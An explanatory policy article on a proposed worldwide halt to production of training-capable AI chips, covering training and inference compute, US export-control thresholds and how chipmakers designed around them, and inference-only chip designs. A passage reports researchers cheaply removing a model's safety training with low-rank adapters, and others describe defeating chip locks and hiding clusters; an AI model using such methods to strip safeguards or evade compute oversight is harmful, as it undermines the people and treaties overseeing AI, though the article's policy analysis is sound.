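# Pausing frontier AI by halting production of training-capable chips: the October 2026 "hard pause" proposal

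## The October 2026 proposal and the basics of AI chips

A hard pause on frontier AI is a proposed worldwide halt to the production of chips that can train the most capable AI models. Factories would keep making another kind of chip, which runs finished models quickly but cannot practically train new ones. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general ability reached so far. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Under a hard pause, people could keep using approved models, and could use more of them each year, but AI companies would get no new hardware for building their successors.

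The design comes from a group around three academics at the University of California, Berkeley: Barry Eichengreen, an economist and historian of the international monetary system; Will Fithian, a statistician; and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and logician who also works on voting theory. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, 2026; English version, *How a pause on frontier AI could work*) presented the idea to newspaper readers in mid-October through the opinion service Project Syndicate. It begins with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has warned that AI threatens humanity's existence, and with others who have gone further by calling for a stop to training new models. Its central claim is that production of training-capable chips can be halted because the supply chains are highly concentrated and have severe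 bottlenecks. This is feasibility in a fairly narrow sense, since it means that governments could stop production once they had agreed to. Whether they would agree, and keep to the agreement for years while chip firms lost revenue, depends more on politics than on where the factories are.

The article followed three months of public argument within the industry. In late July Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on an open letter by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later reached 1,386 signatures, among them those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone together.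 They asked the US government to support an international effort to build such tools, which is a good deal less than asking for a pause. In September Amodei proposed evaluators embedded in the companies and coordinated checkpoints on capability, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). Neither Washington nor Beijing took it up. President Trump rejected a slowdown because America must stay ahead of China, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, while President Xi promoted a China-led open-source AI network at a summit in New Delhi. China's foreign ministry dismissed the American appeals as "fearmongering", Leicht and Singer (2026) noted in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

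Those calls left open what to limit and how to verify it. Leicht observed that the industry had not settled whether to pace models' abilities, the use of computing power, or the split between serving customers and developing new systems. Singer called the science of verification nascent. According to Hsiao, Amodei concedes that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may be unachievable. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts had suggested a deal similar to nuclear arms control. Arms control has usually worked by counting hardware, and a production halt takes a similar approach. Once governments have decided which chips to ban, inspectors need only check whether a factory is making them, without having to judge a model's abilities.

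### Why stop chips and not only training runs

The obvious alternative to halting chip production is to forbid large training runs. To enforce such a ban, inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an agreement in which inspectors would locate a large fraction of the world's AI chips and check that they do only permitted work, such as inference on existing models. The paper also notes a weakness of this method, which is that it covers only the chips that inspectors monitor. A hidden cluster (a group of AI chips concealed from inspectors) could still be used for training.

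The weakness gets worse with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies a five-year pause between the United States and China, points out that computing power keeps growing while both sides obey the ban. A country that starts cheating in the fifth year therefore needs less time to reach the frozen frontier than one that starts in the first, although the gap in ability is the same. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years. A government that hid one chip in every hundred would then have 32 times the secret computing power it began with, and a forbidden training run that would once have taken four years would take about six weeks. Computing power could also grow faster than this. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), in a model of rapid AI progress, assumes that it doubles every six months, or grows eightfold in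 a year and a half.

Stopping production cuts off that growth at the point where governments can see it best. A small number of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips, and *The Closing Window* (2026) judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold and distributed. If the permitted chips really are impractical for training, a halt would keep the hidden cluster from growing, although it would not reveal it. If a determined government could link inference-only chips together and train on them, the treaty would still allow the stock of usable hardware to grow.

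Leaving inference open also creates a problem that bears directly on what the July signers feared, because models that can do AI research do it by inference. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that inspectors would have to make sure nobody was using a capable model for restricted research, and that they would need to watch virtually every relevant cluster because inference takes relatively few chips. Under a hard pause, approved models could keep proposing better training methods on a growing supply of inference-only chips, but researchers would lack new hardware to test those methods at full scale. That is a real handicap, though its size is uncertain, since small experiments need little hardware and the training-capable chips already made would still exist.

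### Weights, training and inference

An AI language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them. It takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and gives a probability for every possible next token. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that today's systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and that nobody can adjust them by hand to give a model a particular goal. General ability largely can't be set by hand either, so a company that wants a more capable model has to run a computation to find its weights.

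Training usually begins from random weights. The chips process a batch of text and measure the error between the model's predictions and the tokens that actually came next. They work backward through the model to calculate how a small change in each weight would have affected that error. These values are called gradients. The chips then shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and move on to the next batch. A large run may repeat this cycle a million times.

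Inference is only the forward half of the cycle. The model takes in tokens and outputs a prediction, and its weights don't change. To write a reply, it predicts one token, adds it to the text and runs again.

After the first stage of training, developers usually use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own scored attempts at a task. For example, the model might write fifty solutions to a programming problem. Software tests them, and the chips then adjust the model's weights to make solutions like the successful ones more likely. Generating each attempt is inference, so reinforcement learning combines training and inference, which a hard pause is meant to separate.

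A model can also give better answers, with its weights unchanged, by spending more tokens on reasoning before it replies. *The Closing Window* lists this inference scaling among the developments that could weaken governments' ability to restrain AI. A hard pause would not stop it, and plentiful fast inference chips would make it cheaper.

### How much computation each takes

Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Two approximations cover most of it:

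- Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.
- Inference takes about 2 × parameters for each token.

The 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. The backward half of a training cycle takes about twice as much computation as the forward half, because the chips must calculate gradients both for the weights and for the intermediate results that pass between the model's layers. This adds 4, for a total of 6. Both formulas leave out the computation that relates each token to the ones before it, which becomes substantial in long texts. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any given token, and only those active weights count in the formulas.

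Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text, a modest run by 2026 standards, takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need about 475 years. Two thousand such chips working as one machine would need 87 days. Generating a token takes only 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so one chip can do the arithmetic for a thousand-token reply in half a second.

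By the same formulas, inference can account for most of the arithmetic in reinforcement learning. Generating an attempt takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and learning from it takes 6. If the model learns from every attempt, inference is a quarter of the total. If it generates ten attempts and learns from only the best, inference takes 20 FLOP for every 6 used for learning, or 77 percent of the total.

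### Memory and the traffic between chips

Arithmetic is only part of the difference. During inference a chip needs the weights at hand and little else that grows with the size of the model, and one byte per weight often gives enough precision. Training needs the gradients as well. It also needs a more precise copy of the weights, because tiny changes would otherwise vanish in rounding, and two running averages per weight that steady the size of each adjustment. A common recipe adds up like this:

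| Bytes per parameter | Training | Inference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Working weights | 2 | 1 |
| Gradients | 2 | 0 |
| Precise copy of the weights | 4 | 0 |
| Two running averages | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 1 |
| Total for 100 billion parameters | 1,600 GB | 100 GB |

Some training recipes lower the figures in the training column by storing these values less precisely. Training also needs memory for intermediate results used in the backward half of the cycle, and inference needs additional memory for a record of the conversation so far.

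One copy of the example model takes up 1,600 gigabytes during training, so it has to be spread over many chips. If the developer uses 16 chips per copy, the 2,000 chips hold 125 copies, and each copy works on a different part of the batch. The copies must average their gradients at the end of every cycle, or they would become 125 different models. With batches of 10 million tokens, the run takes a million cycles of about 7.5 seconds each. By the usual method, every chip sends about 25 gigabytes per cycle and receives as much. A data-center link of 50 gigabytes per second handles that in half a second, but an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second would take 200 seconds, which would stretch the 87-day run to more than six years. Communication among the 16 chips that share a copy is even more demanding, because they must exchange intermediate results within each cycle, layer by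 layer.

That calculation assumes that the copies average their gradients every cycle. Researchers have developed methods that let distant groups of chips train separately for many cycles and synchronize only occasionally, though this makes training somewhat less efficient. *The Closing Window* lists such distributed training as another threat to governments' control. How much slow links hinder training therefore depends partly on algorithms, which keep improving.

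### The parts of an AI chip

An AI chip, as the industry uses the term, is a module containing several pieces of silicon. The processor at its center has thousands of small circuits that multiply and add in parallel, along with a little very fast memory. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor hold the weights and send them to it at several terabytes per second. The processor and the memory come from different production lines, often in different companies' chip factories (fabs), and a further step called advanced packaging joins them. The interconnect is the set of links through which the module exchanges data with others. The fastest links connect chips within a server or rack, and slower network links connect the racks into a cluster.

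The two jobs place different demands on these parts. To generate one token for one user, the processor has to read all the weights from memory. The weights in the example take up 100 gigabytes, so HBM that delivers 4 terabytes per second can supply them 40 times a second. The thousand-token reply that needed half a second of arithmetic therefore takes 25 seconds, and the processor sits idle for most of that time. Operators avoid much of this idle time by serving many users at once, since one read of the weights can produce a token for each of them. Training processes data in huge batches, so it keeps the processor busy and depends far more on arithmetic speed and the interconnect.

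A designer who wanted a chip that runs models well but trains them badly might therefore start by weakening the interconnect. This is harder to do for the largest models, because even running them requires several chips to work together. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes, several times what the HBM on one module holds. The links that connect chips to run such a model can also carry gradients during training.

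## Deciding which chips count as training-capable

Governments would need numerical criteria to write Eichengreen and colleagues' distinction into a treaty, since an inspector can measure the speed of a chip's memory but not its purpose. Setting those criteria is difficult because any processor that can multiply and add can train a model, given enough copies or enough time. A chip is training-capable if a large number of them could train a frontier model at a practical cost and speed, but "large" and "practical" are matters of degree.

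Drafters have to pick a quantity to measure and a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that drafters can state a limit as total computation, computation per second or a composite score, and that they must also name the types of chip to track.

### What a rule could measure

Arithmetic speed is the obvious criterion, because training is mostly arithmetic. US regulators measure it by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast and gets the same score. A limit on TPP covers every chip fast enough to be attractive for training. It also covers many chips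 built for inference, since serving many users at once takes a lot of arithmetic too, and it leaves out slow chips that a developer could buy in bulk.

A rule could instead restrict the precision of the numbers a chip can process, but training and running models no longer differ much in the precision they use. Developers traditionally trained with 16- and 32-bit numbers and ran finished models with 8 or 4 bits, so a chip without fast 16-bit arithmetic would have been a poor choice for training. But the Chinese company DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for training its V3 model in 8 bits in 2024, and Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in 4 bits. Allowing only whole-number arithmetic would be a stricter limit, because gradients vary enormously in size and whole numbers represent them badly. Programmers could still combine several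 low-precision operations into a more precise one, though this would be slower.

Memory capacity is a poor test of whether a chip can be used for training. Training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with one for inference, but a developer can spread those bytes over the whole cluster. Two thousand chips with only 32 gigabytes each have 64,000 gigabytes in total, forty times what one copy of a 100-billion-parameter model needs during training. Memory bandwidth is an even worse test because it usually limits inference more than training, so a cap on it would mainly slow the chips that a hard pause is supposed to allow.

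Training and running models differ most in the interconnect speed they need. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five limit bandwidth or latency, while two limit arithmetic rate or precision. But the largest models need fast links even to run. Designers can also do without many of the links by making the chip bigger. Cerebras, a California company, turns most of a silicon wafer into a single processor with 900,000 cores, which exchange data across the wafer. Customers train models on it even though its external connections carry only 1.2 terabits per second.

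The remaining measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Limiting density stops companies from avoiding a TPP limit by dividing a large chip into smaller ones. If regulators banned chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a company could split the H100's design into four chips of just under 4,000 each and sell them together. Each small chip would have the same density as the original, about 19, so a density limit would cover it. To get under that limit, the company would have to spread the arithmetic over more silicon, which raises the cost, or use an older manufacturing process. However, density isn't specific to training, and any efficient modern chip scores high.

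### The American thresholds

The United States has been trying out such definitions since October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it had both a score of at least 4,800 on the scale later named TPP and a total data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second across its inputs and outputs, counting both directions and excluding memory. Nvidia's A100, then its main data-center chip, narrowly qualified, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

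Within weeks, Nvidia had a substitute, the A800, which was an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, which followed in 2023, was an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. Both kept their full speed at the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and Chinese companies could buy them legally until the rule changed.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, according to its technical report of December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The training formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip sustained roughly 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. That is not far below the 4 × 10¹⁴ that an unrestricted H100 might sustain in a well-run cluster.

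DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the slower links. They sent each token to chips in at most four servers and set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on every chip to manage communication while the rest went on computing. But this limit was mild, so the run doesn't show that interconnect limits can't work. Even after the cut, an H800 exchanged data within its server about three times as fast as over the network between servers, and the limit still allowed full-speed network cards. To prevent the run, a limit would have had to slow the network as well.

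The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the test that October by replacing interconnect bandwidth with performance density, as the National Law Review noted. A data-center chip now falls in the top restricted class if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lower class covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming chips, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

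Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the new thresholds, as it had with the old ones. Its H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, both just low enough to keep it out of the lower class. Because the rules no longer limited interconnect speed, the H20 got back the full 900 gigabytes per second. The RTX 5090D, a gaming card for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 4,750 by Nvidia's published figures. In April 2025 the government stopped relying on the formula for the H20 and told Nvidia that it needed a license for that chip and for any other that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or the two combined.

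Policy then loosened for a while. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Its ceilings of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth are high enough to include Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 but faster memory.

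The latest change took effect on November 19, 2026, and mostly concerns who uses the chips and where. It adds a license requirement for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters also need licenses to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced no new performance threshold, so the October 2023 thresholds still appear to define an advanced chip. Defining the chips has not been enough to keep them out of China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026)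 estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up there.

Classification errors do more harm under a production halt than under an export rule. If BIS restricts a gaming card by accident, Americans can still buy it, whereas under a hard pause nobody could. A chip that slips under an export threshold narrows one country's lead, but under a production halt the same error would let every developer in the world keep adding training hardware. The US government can also raise its export threshold as American chips improve, as it did in January 2026, while a pause would have to keep its threshold fixed for years.

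### Five chips under two definitions

The tests of October 2022 and October 2023 are useful candidates for a treaty because chip designers have already tried to get around both. The table applies them to published figures for five chips. Under the 2022 test, factories would stop making any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The 2023 test used here, for the top class, covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The RTX 5090 is a gaming card. The GroqChip, Groq's first product, is a dedicated inference chip that keeps a model's weights in very fast memory on the processor itself and has no HBM.

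| Chip | TPP | Density | Links, both directions (GB/s) | Memory | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 80 GB at 3.35 TB/s | Stop | Stop |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 80 GB at 3.35 TB/s | Allow | Stop |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 96 GB at 4 TB/s | Allow | Allow |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 8.9 | 128 | 32 GB at 1.8 TB/s | Allow | Stop |
| GroqChip | 6,000 | 8.3 | 480 | 0.23 GB at 80 TB/s | Allow | Stop |

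The 2022 test excludes the H800, even though that chip is plainly training-capable. The 2023 test corrects that mistake but would also halt production of a gaming card and an inference chip.

Both tests allow the H20, which is probably also an error. An H20 does training arithmetic at 15 percent of the H100's speed, so a run that occupies 2,000 H100s for 87 days would need about 13,400 H20s to finish in the same time, if both worked at the same fraction of their peak speed. Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for one quarter in 2025, which at $12,000 to $15,000 apiece comes to more than 300,000 chips. Yet the H20 also reads its memory faster than an H100, so it generates text very well. With much weaker links between chips, it would be close to the kind of chip that a hard pause is meant to let factories make.

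The RTX 5090 is harder to judge. It has no fast links to other chips and exchanges data only through the slot that connects it to its host computer. Its TPP overstates its usefulness for training, because the card runs at half that speed when it keeps running sums at 32-bit precision, as training usually requires. Even at half speed, it performs about 209 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 148 trillion for the H20. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer cards from their analysis and leave open whether people could use them to break an agreement. A drafter who exempts gaming cards is relying almost entirely on their slow connections to limit their use in training.

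Groq's chip is the clearest false alarm, because a developer would need about 7,000 of them to hold one copy of the 100-billion-parameter example during training, compared with more than 400 to run it. The chip's TPP of 6,000 comes from 8-bit whole-number arithmetic. If regulators counted only the floating-point arithmetic that training normally uses, its TPP would fall to about 3,000 and its density to 4.1. The chip would then fall outside the 2023 test in the table, although BIS's lower class would still cover it.

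How well a rule sorts chips depends largely on whether "and" or "or" joins its thresholds. If a chip must exceed two limits to be illegal, designers lower the one that matters less to their customers, as Nvidia did with the H800. If exceeding either limit is enough, the rule also bans chips that are strong in one respect but nearly useless for training. A ban on chips that combine a TPP of at least 1,600, links of at least 300 gigabytes per second and at least 16 gigabytes of memory would sort all five chips sensibly. But those numbers fit chips that already exist, and designers of new chips will know the limits and can design around them.

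### Clusters, and a test for the factory

None of the five can train a frontier model alone. That takes a cluster, so the rule could apply to clusters instead. *The Closing Window* considers an agreement in which governments move every group of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centers. Inspectors would have to find those groups to enforce it. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but DeepSeek's cluster was a fifth of that size.

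A production halt applies in factories, before any cluster exists, so its drafters have to judge each chip by the clusters that somebody could later build from it. Those clusters depend on how many chips the factories make. If a permitted chip is a tenth as useful for training as an H100, factories can make up the difference by producing ten times as many. A limit on each chip's performance may therefore also require a limit on total output, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of plentiful inference.

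Drafters could make "practical" more precise by requiring that a given training run cost some multiple more on permitted chips than on banned ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for V3, that computation would cost about $700 million on H100s sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If permitted chips made it ten times as expensive, it would cost $7 billion, which the largest AI companies and many governments could pay. Few could pay the $70 billion it would cost at a hundred times the original price. The margin would have to be large at signing, because better training methods will shrink it.

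Drafters also have to decide at what point in production to apply the test. The H100, H800 and H20 all begin as the same 814-square-millimeter piece of silicon with 80 billion transistors. Nvidia then disables some processing blocks or slows the links, so a wafer leaving the fab could become any of the three. The October 2022 rule partly addressed this by covering chips "programmable to have" the forbidden link speed. For a hard pause, it would be safer to classify silicon by the most it could do with every part working, which would stop the H20 along with the H100. A company that wanted to sell inference-only chips would then have to design them that way from the start.

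Factories already apply a roughly similar test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires fabs and packaging companies to presume that a logic chip made with an advanced process belongs in the top restricted class. A designer with US approval can vouch that it doesn't. Otherwise, a trusted fab or packaging company must confirm that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors, with higher limits from 2027 for packages without HBM. The factory can estimate the count from the silicon area and the process, without relying on a data sheet. Groq's chip passes with about 27 billion transistors, and the H20 fails. The processor in some Apple laptops also fails, with 92 billion, which is why the rule needs approved designers. Morrison Foerster explain that the November 2026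 rule narrows the ways around the presumption for chips from designers without approved or authorized status.

Such a presumption suits a production halt because no new design can be produced until somebody shows that it is permissible. But it relies on the approved designer's word, and under a hard pause the companies vouching for designs would be the ones losing sales. A treaty would therefore have to give that job to inspectors who can examine the designs themselves.

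## Making inference chips that cannot practically train

An inspector would need to know what makes a new chip design acceptable. Eichengreen and colleagues describe the permitted chips by function, as chips that run approved models fast but are impractical for training new ones. Several kinds of chip could fit that description. The mention of approved models suggests a chip tied to particular models, since an ordinary inference chip runs whatever weights its owner loads. Engineers could tie a chip to a model through the chip's wiring or with a lock, but a lock is much easier to defeat.

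A chip that "cannot practically train" must be both too expensive to train on as sold and too hard to convert. A chip that makes training a hundred times as expensive offers little protection if a software change can reduce that to twice as expensive. Difficulty of conversion probably matters more, because the most likely violator is a government with good engineers and several years to work on the problem.

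### What a trillion-parameter model needs

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 0.5 terabytes if each is stored in 4 bits, or half a byte. Training the model by the common method takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes, which is 32 times as much. Even if a developer halved the precision of every value stored during training, training would need 16 times as much memory as inference.

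The table shows how many chips of four kinds it would take to hold each amount. The speeds are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and come from Intelligibberish's *Taalas HC1* (2026).

| Chip | Memory for weights | Tokens per second, Llama 3.1 8B | Chips to run a trillion parameters | Chips to hold its training state |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 594 | 3 | 84 |
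| Groq | 0.23 GB | 600 | about 2,200 | about 70,000 |
| Cerebras | 44 GB | about 2,000 | 12 | 364 |
| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion fixed weights | 17,000 | 125 | impossible |

Groq's speed comes from many chips working together, since even the small model fills about 35 of them at one byte per weight.

The last column overstates how much limited memory hinders training. Frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips, so 84 B200s are easy to find, and a large AI company could buy 70,000 small chips. Chips can also use external memory. Cerebras's customers train models much larger than 44 gigabytes by keeping the weights in separate memory cabinets and streaming them to the processor. A designer who relies on small memory to prevent training therefore also has to leave out fast connections to external memory.

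### Weights in the wiring

The firmest way to tie a chip to a model is to build the model's weights into the chip. Taalas, a Canadian startup, does this in its HC1, which heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes as a technology demonstrator. A fab prints a chip in layers through patterned plates called masks. On the HC1, the pattern of certain layers sets the value of every weight in Llama 3.1 8B. Each weight sits in the circuit that multiplies by it, so the chip never fetches weights from memory.

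That accounts for most of the speed. To give one user 17,000 tokens per second, a conventional chip would have to read about 4 gigabytes of weights 17,000 times a second. That is 68 terabytes per second, about 20 times what an H100's memory can deliver. The arithmetic would use only roughly a quarter of the H100's peak. The 17,000 figure comes from the manufacturer, Taalas, but the company also put a public demonstration online. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that it was so fast that a video would look more like a screenshot.

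The chip is also cheap to make and run. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) says it costs a twentieth as much to build as the Cerebras chip and uses a tenth of the power. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives a cost of about three-quarters of a cent per million tokens, compared with the 10 cents that Cerebras charged for the same model in February 2026. That comparison may overstate Taalas's advantage, because a price charged to customers normally includes a profit. The HC1 also rounds its weights heavily, to a mix of 3 and 6 bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. Taalas plans to use 4 bits in its next generation, according to Willison.

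It is much less certain whether the method works for frontier models. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* points out that the HC1 is almost as large as an H100 yet holds only 8 billion parameters, while frontier models have up to a trillion. For DeepSeek's R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, Taalas gives figures of 12,000 tokens per second per user and 7.6 cents per million tokens, using 30 chips. Wccftech reports that Taalas has already done this, but The Kaitchup calls it a simulation. A simulation is more likely, because each of the 30 chips would have to hold about 22 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the HC1.

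Fixed wiring blocks training at two steps. In the backward pass, error signals must travel through each layer's weights in reverse, and circuits built only for the forward direction can't do that. The chip also can't update its weights, because they are part of its physical structure. Software can't remove either limit. An owner who wanted different weights would need new chips from a fab, where a hard pause already places inspectors. The HC1 has about 53 billion transistors, so it would fail the 30-billion-transistor test in the American factory rule. A treaty that borrowed that test would need an exemption for hardwired chips.

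There is one significant gap. The HC1 has some rewritable memory, and CNX Software reports that it accepts low-rank adapters, a common tool for adjusting a model without touching its original weights. Where a layer would normally multiply its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*, an adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, *A* and *B*:

output = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, in which *A* has 16 rows and *B* has 16 columns, contains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many. The owner can train those numbers on another machine and load them onto the chip.

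The Kaitchup presents this as an advantage because a skilled developer can keep adapting an old model, but it is a weakness for a treaty because small adapters can greatly change a model's behavior. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues used adapters to undo the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A model that inspectors approved because it refused to help with weapons might therefore stop refusing once its owner loaded an adapter.

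### Programmable inference chips

Etched, a startup in California, builds the structure of a model into its chip but leaves the weights changeable. Nearly all language models are transformers, which repeat the same few operations in every layer. Etched's Sohu chip runs only transformers, so its designers could replace general-purpose control circuits with more circuits for arithmetic. When Etched announced Sohu in 2024, it claimed a server with eight of the chips would produce 500,000 tokens per second on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 23,000 for eight H100s. Etched had no chips on sale at the time. Its figure is also a total across many users, so it isn't comparable with Taalas's figure for a single user.

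Specializing a chip for transformers does little to prevent training. The backward pass, like the forward pass, consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and the frontier models that a pause is meant to prevent would probably be transformers. A designer could leave out the circuits that save intermediate results or calculate updates, but an owner could do some of that work on an ordinary processor. Each Sohu chip also has 144 gigabytes of HBM, so a cluster would have ample room for training state.

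Groq's approach is more mature. Its customers have used its chips commercially for years, and in December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license the technology in a deal reported at $20 billion. Groq spreads a model over hundreds of chips, each storing part of the weights in fast on-chip memory. Software schedules in advance how each token's intermediate results move from chip to chip. In 2025 Groq charged 8 cents per million output tokens for Llama 3.1 8B.

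Storage is the only training step that this design obstructs. Groq's memory is rewritable, and on-chip memory does not rule out backward calculations. Cerebras, which also uses on-chip memory, launched its inference service on the same wafer-sized processor that other customers use for training. At launch, the service ran Llama 3.1 8B at 1,800 tokens per second and the 70-billion-parameter version at 450 (Willison, 2024). Converting a Groq-style chip to training would mean writing new software and buying a great many chips, which is expensive, but a government could do it without a fab.

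### Small groups with slow links

A cap on interconnect speed would also hinder inference on the largest models, which need several chips just to run. One solution is to allow fast links only within a small sealed group of chips and keep every connection out of the group slow. Researchers at the policy institute RAND described such a "fixed set" of chips in 2024.

The limits on memory and link speed reinforce each other. Eight chips with 80 gigabytes each have 640 gigabytes in total. They could run the trillion-parameter model with 140 gigabytes left for users' conversations, but they could hold the training state of only a 40-billion-parameter model. Many eight-chip groups could train copies of that smaller model together by averaging their gradients. With the usual method, each group would send about 160 gigabytes per cycle, which would take 21 minutes over a link of one gigabit per second.

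The slow link alone would not be an effective limit for long. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023, in experiments with small models, that groups could synchronize once every 500 cycles with little loss. That would cut the average time from 21 minutes to less than 3 seconds per cycle. The model would still have to fit inside one group. A developer could divide a larger model among several groups, but data for every token would then have to cross the slow links twice in each cycle. How much this would slow training depends on methods that are still improving, so drafters would need to set the limits on memory and links with a wide margin.

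This design only slightly slows models that fit within a group. It also uses familiar parts, since Nvidia sold chips with reduced links for years. How hard the chips are to convert for training depends on how the manufacturer limits the links. An owner would have to rebuild the hardware if the silicon lacks the circuits for fast external links, but may find a way to switch those circuits on if the manufacturer has only disabled them.

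### Locks that accept only signed weights

A lock could make a programmable chip behave somewhat like a hardwired one. The treaty's inspectors would compute a fingerprint of an approved model's weights, a short number that changes if any weight changes, and sign it with a secret key. The chip would carry the matching public key. Each time its owner loaded a model, the chip would recompute the fingerprint and run the model only if the signature was valid. Checking half a terabyte of weights might take a minute or two at startup, and the chip would then run at full speed.

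Such a lock blocks the weight update, since changed weights have no valid signature. But checking weights only when they are loaded isn't enough, because a program running on the chip could alter them afterward. It could also bring in unapproved weights disguised as ordinary input, since a multiplier handles both the same way. The lock would therefore also have to restrict the chip to signed inference software.

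Chipmakers already use signatures to protect the basic software on their processors, so the components are mature, but their record against determined owners is worse. In 2021 Nvidia released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limiter that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to keep miners from buying cards meant for gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit, and by May 2022 miners had software that fully unlocked most of the restricted cards. A government that wanted a secret frontier model would try much harder than miners who wanted a few dollars a month from each card, and one flaw could unlock every chip of the same design.

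On this evidence, the strongest design would combine base weights fixed in the wiring, a lock on the adapter memory, and slow links out of a small group of chips. Someone who broke the lock could load their own adapters but still could not replace the base model.

### Reinforcement learning and other indirect help

Even a chip that could never train a model might speed up training elsewhere, because much of reinforcement learning is inference. If a model makes ten attempts at each problem and learns from only the best, a developer could move 20 of every 26 FLOP to new inference-only chips and leave the other 6 to the training-capable chips made before the halt. Those older chips could then do 4.3 times as much reinforcement learning. If the model learned from every attempt, they could do only a third more.

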